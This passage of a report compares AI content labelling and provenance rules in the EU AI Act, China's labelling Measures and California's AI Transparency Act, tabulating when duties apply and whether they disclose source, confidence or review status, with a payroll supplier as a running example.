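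Most business handoffs fall outside the deployer's duty. The payroll supplier, for example, is not covered because it sends its answers to one customer and does not publish them. The answers may still contain the provider's machine-readable mark, but it would show only that a model had produced the words.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The March 2026 draft, analysed by Sekwenz in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), generally asked providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. It also encouraged them to record the system, the provider,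 the time and, for altered content, the type of change. Such a record is closer to a source field than a bare "AI-generated" label, but it doesn't link a claim to its evidence.

Other articles of the EU AI Act set out what companies must tell one another. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their own systems, with an exemption for some open-source models. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and the measures for human oversight. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs.

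The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed several of these duties.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
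| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

By the end of December 2026, the marking and disclosure rules apply in full, but the duty to tell deployers about a high-risk system's accuracy does not yet apply.

### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI output and a label in the file's metadata. The metadata label identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the service provider's name or code and a content number.

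Platforms that distribute content must look for this label and grade what they find.

| What the platform finds | Grade |
|---|---|
| A metadata label that identifies the content as AI-generated | Confirmed |
| No metadata label, but the user declares that AI generated it | Possible |
| No metadata label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected |

The platform must then show readers a matching notice and add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. The metadata therefore identifies both the service that made the content and the platform that passed it on.

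The grades show how confident the platform is that AI made the content, not whether the content is true. A correct expiry date can therefore carry a "confirmed" label, while a false date that a person typed needs no label.

The Measures also allow a provider to supply content without the visible label at a user's request, but only if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it. The provider must log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label.

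A company that works in several countries can't assume that one label meets every country's rules. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an AI agent that complies with Article 50 in Europe may still break China's labelling rules.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to 2 August 2026. Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. Companies must also offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' content. The Act does not cover text, so it would not help the security team with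 a supplier's written answers.

Under the Act, a company that licenses its system to another must require the licensee by contract to maintain the system's ability to add the disclosures. If the company learns that the licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The rules on keeping provenance data start later, on 1 January 2027. Large online platforms must then detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, such as Content Credentials, and let users inspect it. They also must not knowingly strip this data, to the extent technically feasible.

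### The three fields compared

These laws mostly require companies to disclose that AI made something, and rarely to disclose how likely a claim is to be right or who has checked it.

| Law | Source | Confidence | Review status | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | AI origin | No | No, but review can remove the duty to label text | Yes |
| EU, Article 53 | Documentation of the model | No | No | Yes, except for some older models |
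| EU, Article 13 | Description of the high-risk system | Accuracy of the system, not of each claim | Oversight measures, not checks of each output | No |
| China, labelling measures | AI origin, provider and content number | Only how certain the AI origin is | No | Yes |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider, system, version, time and identifier; no text | No | No | Yes for providers, no for platforms |

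None of these laws requires a link between a claim and the passage that supports it, so even their coverage of sources is more limited than the source column suggests.

The AI Act has one strong rule on review. When police or others use a high-risk system to identify people remotely, for instance from camera images, Article 14 generally forbids them to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. Together, these requirements come close to a full review entry, but they cover a narrow use and have been postponed to December 2027 along with the other duties for high-risk systems.

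Other laws can penalise a failure to check AI output without requiring a record of the check. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the special master sanctioned two law firms over citations that neither had verified, although no AI labelling law was involved. Such a penalty comes after the harm, and the next receiver still doesn't know what has been checked. A payroll supplier could comply with every law in the table and still send "valid until March 2027" without disclosing that its own staff had supplied the date, so the buyer has to ask for that entry in the contract.
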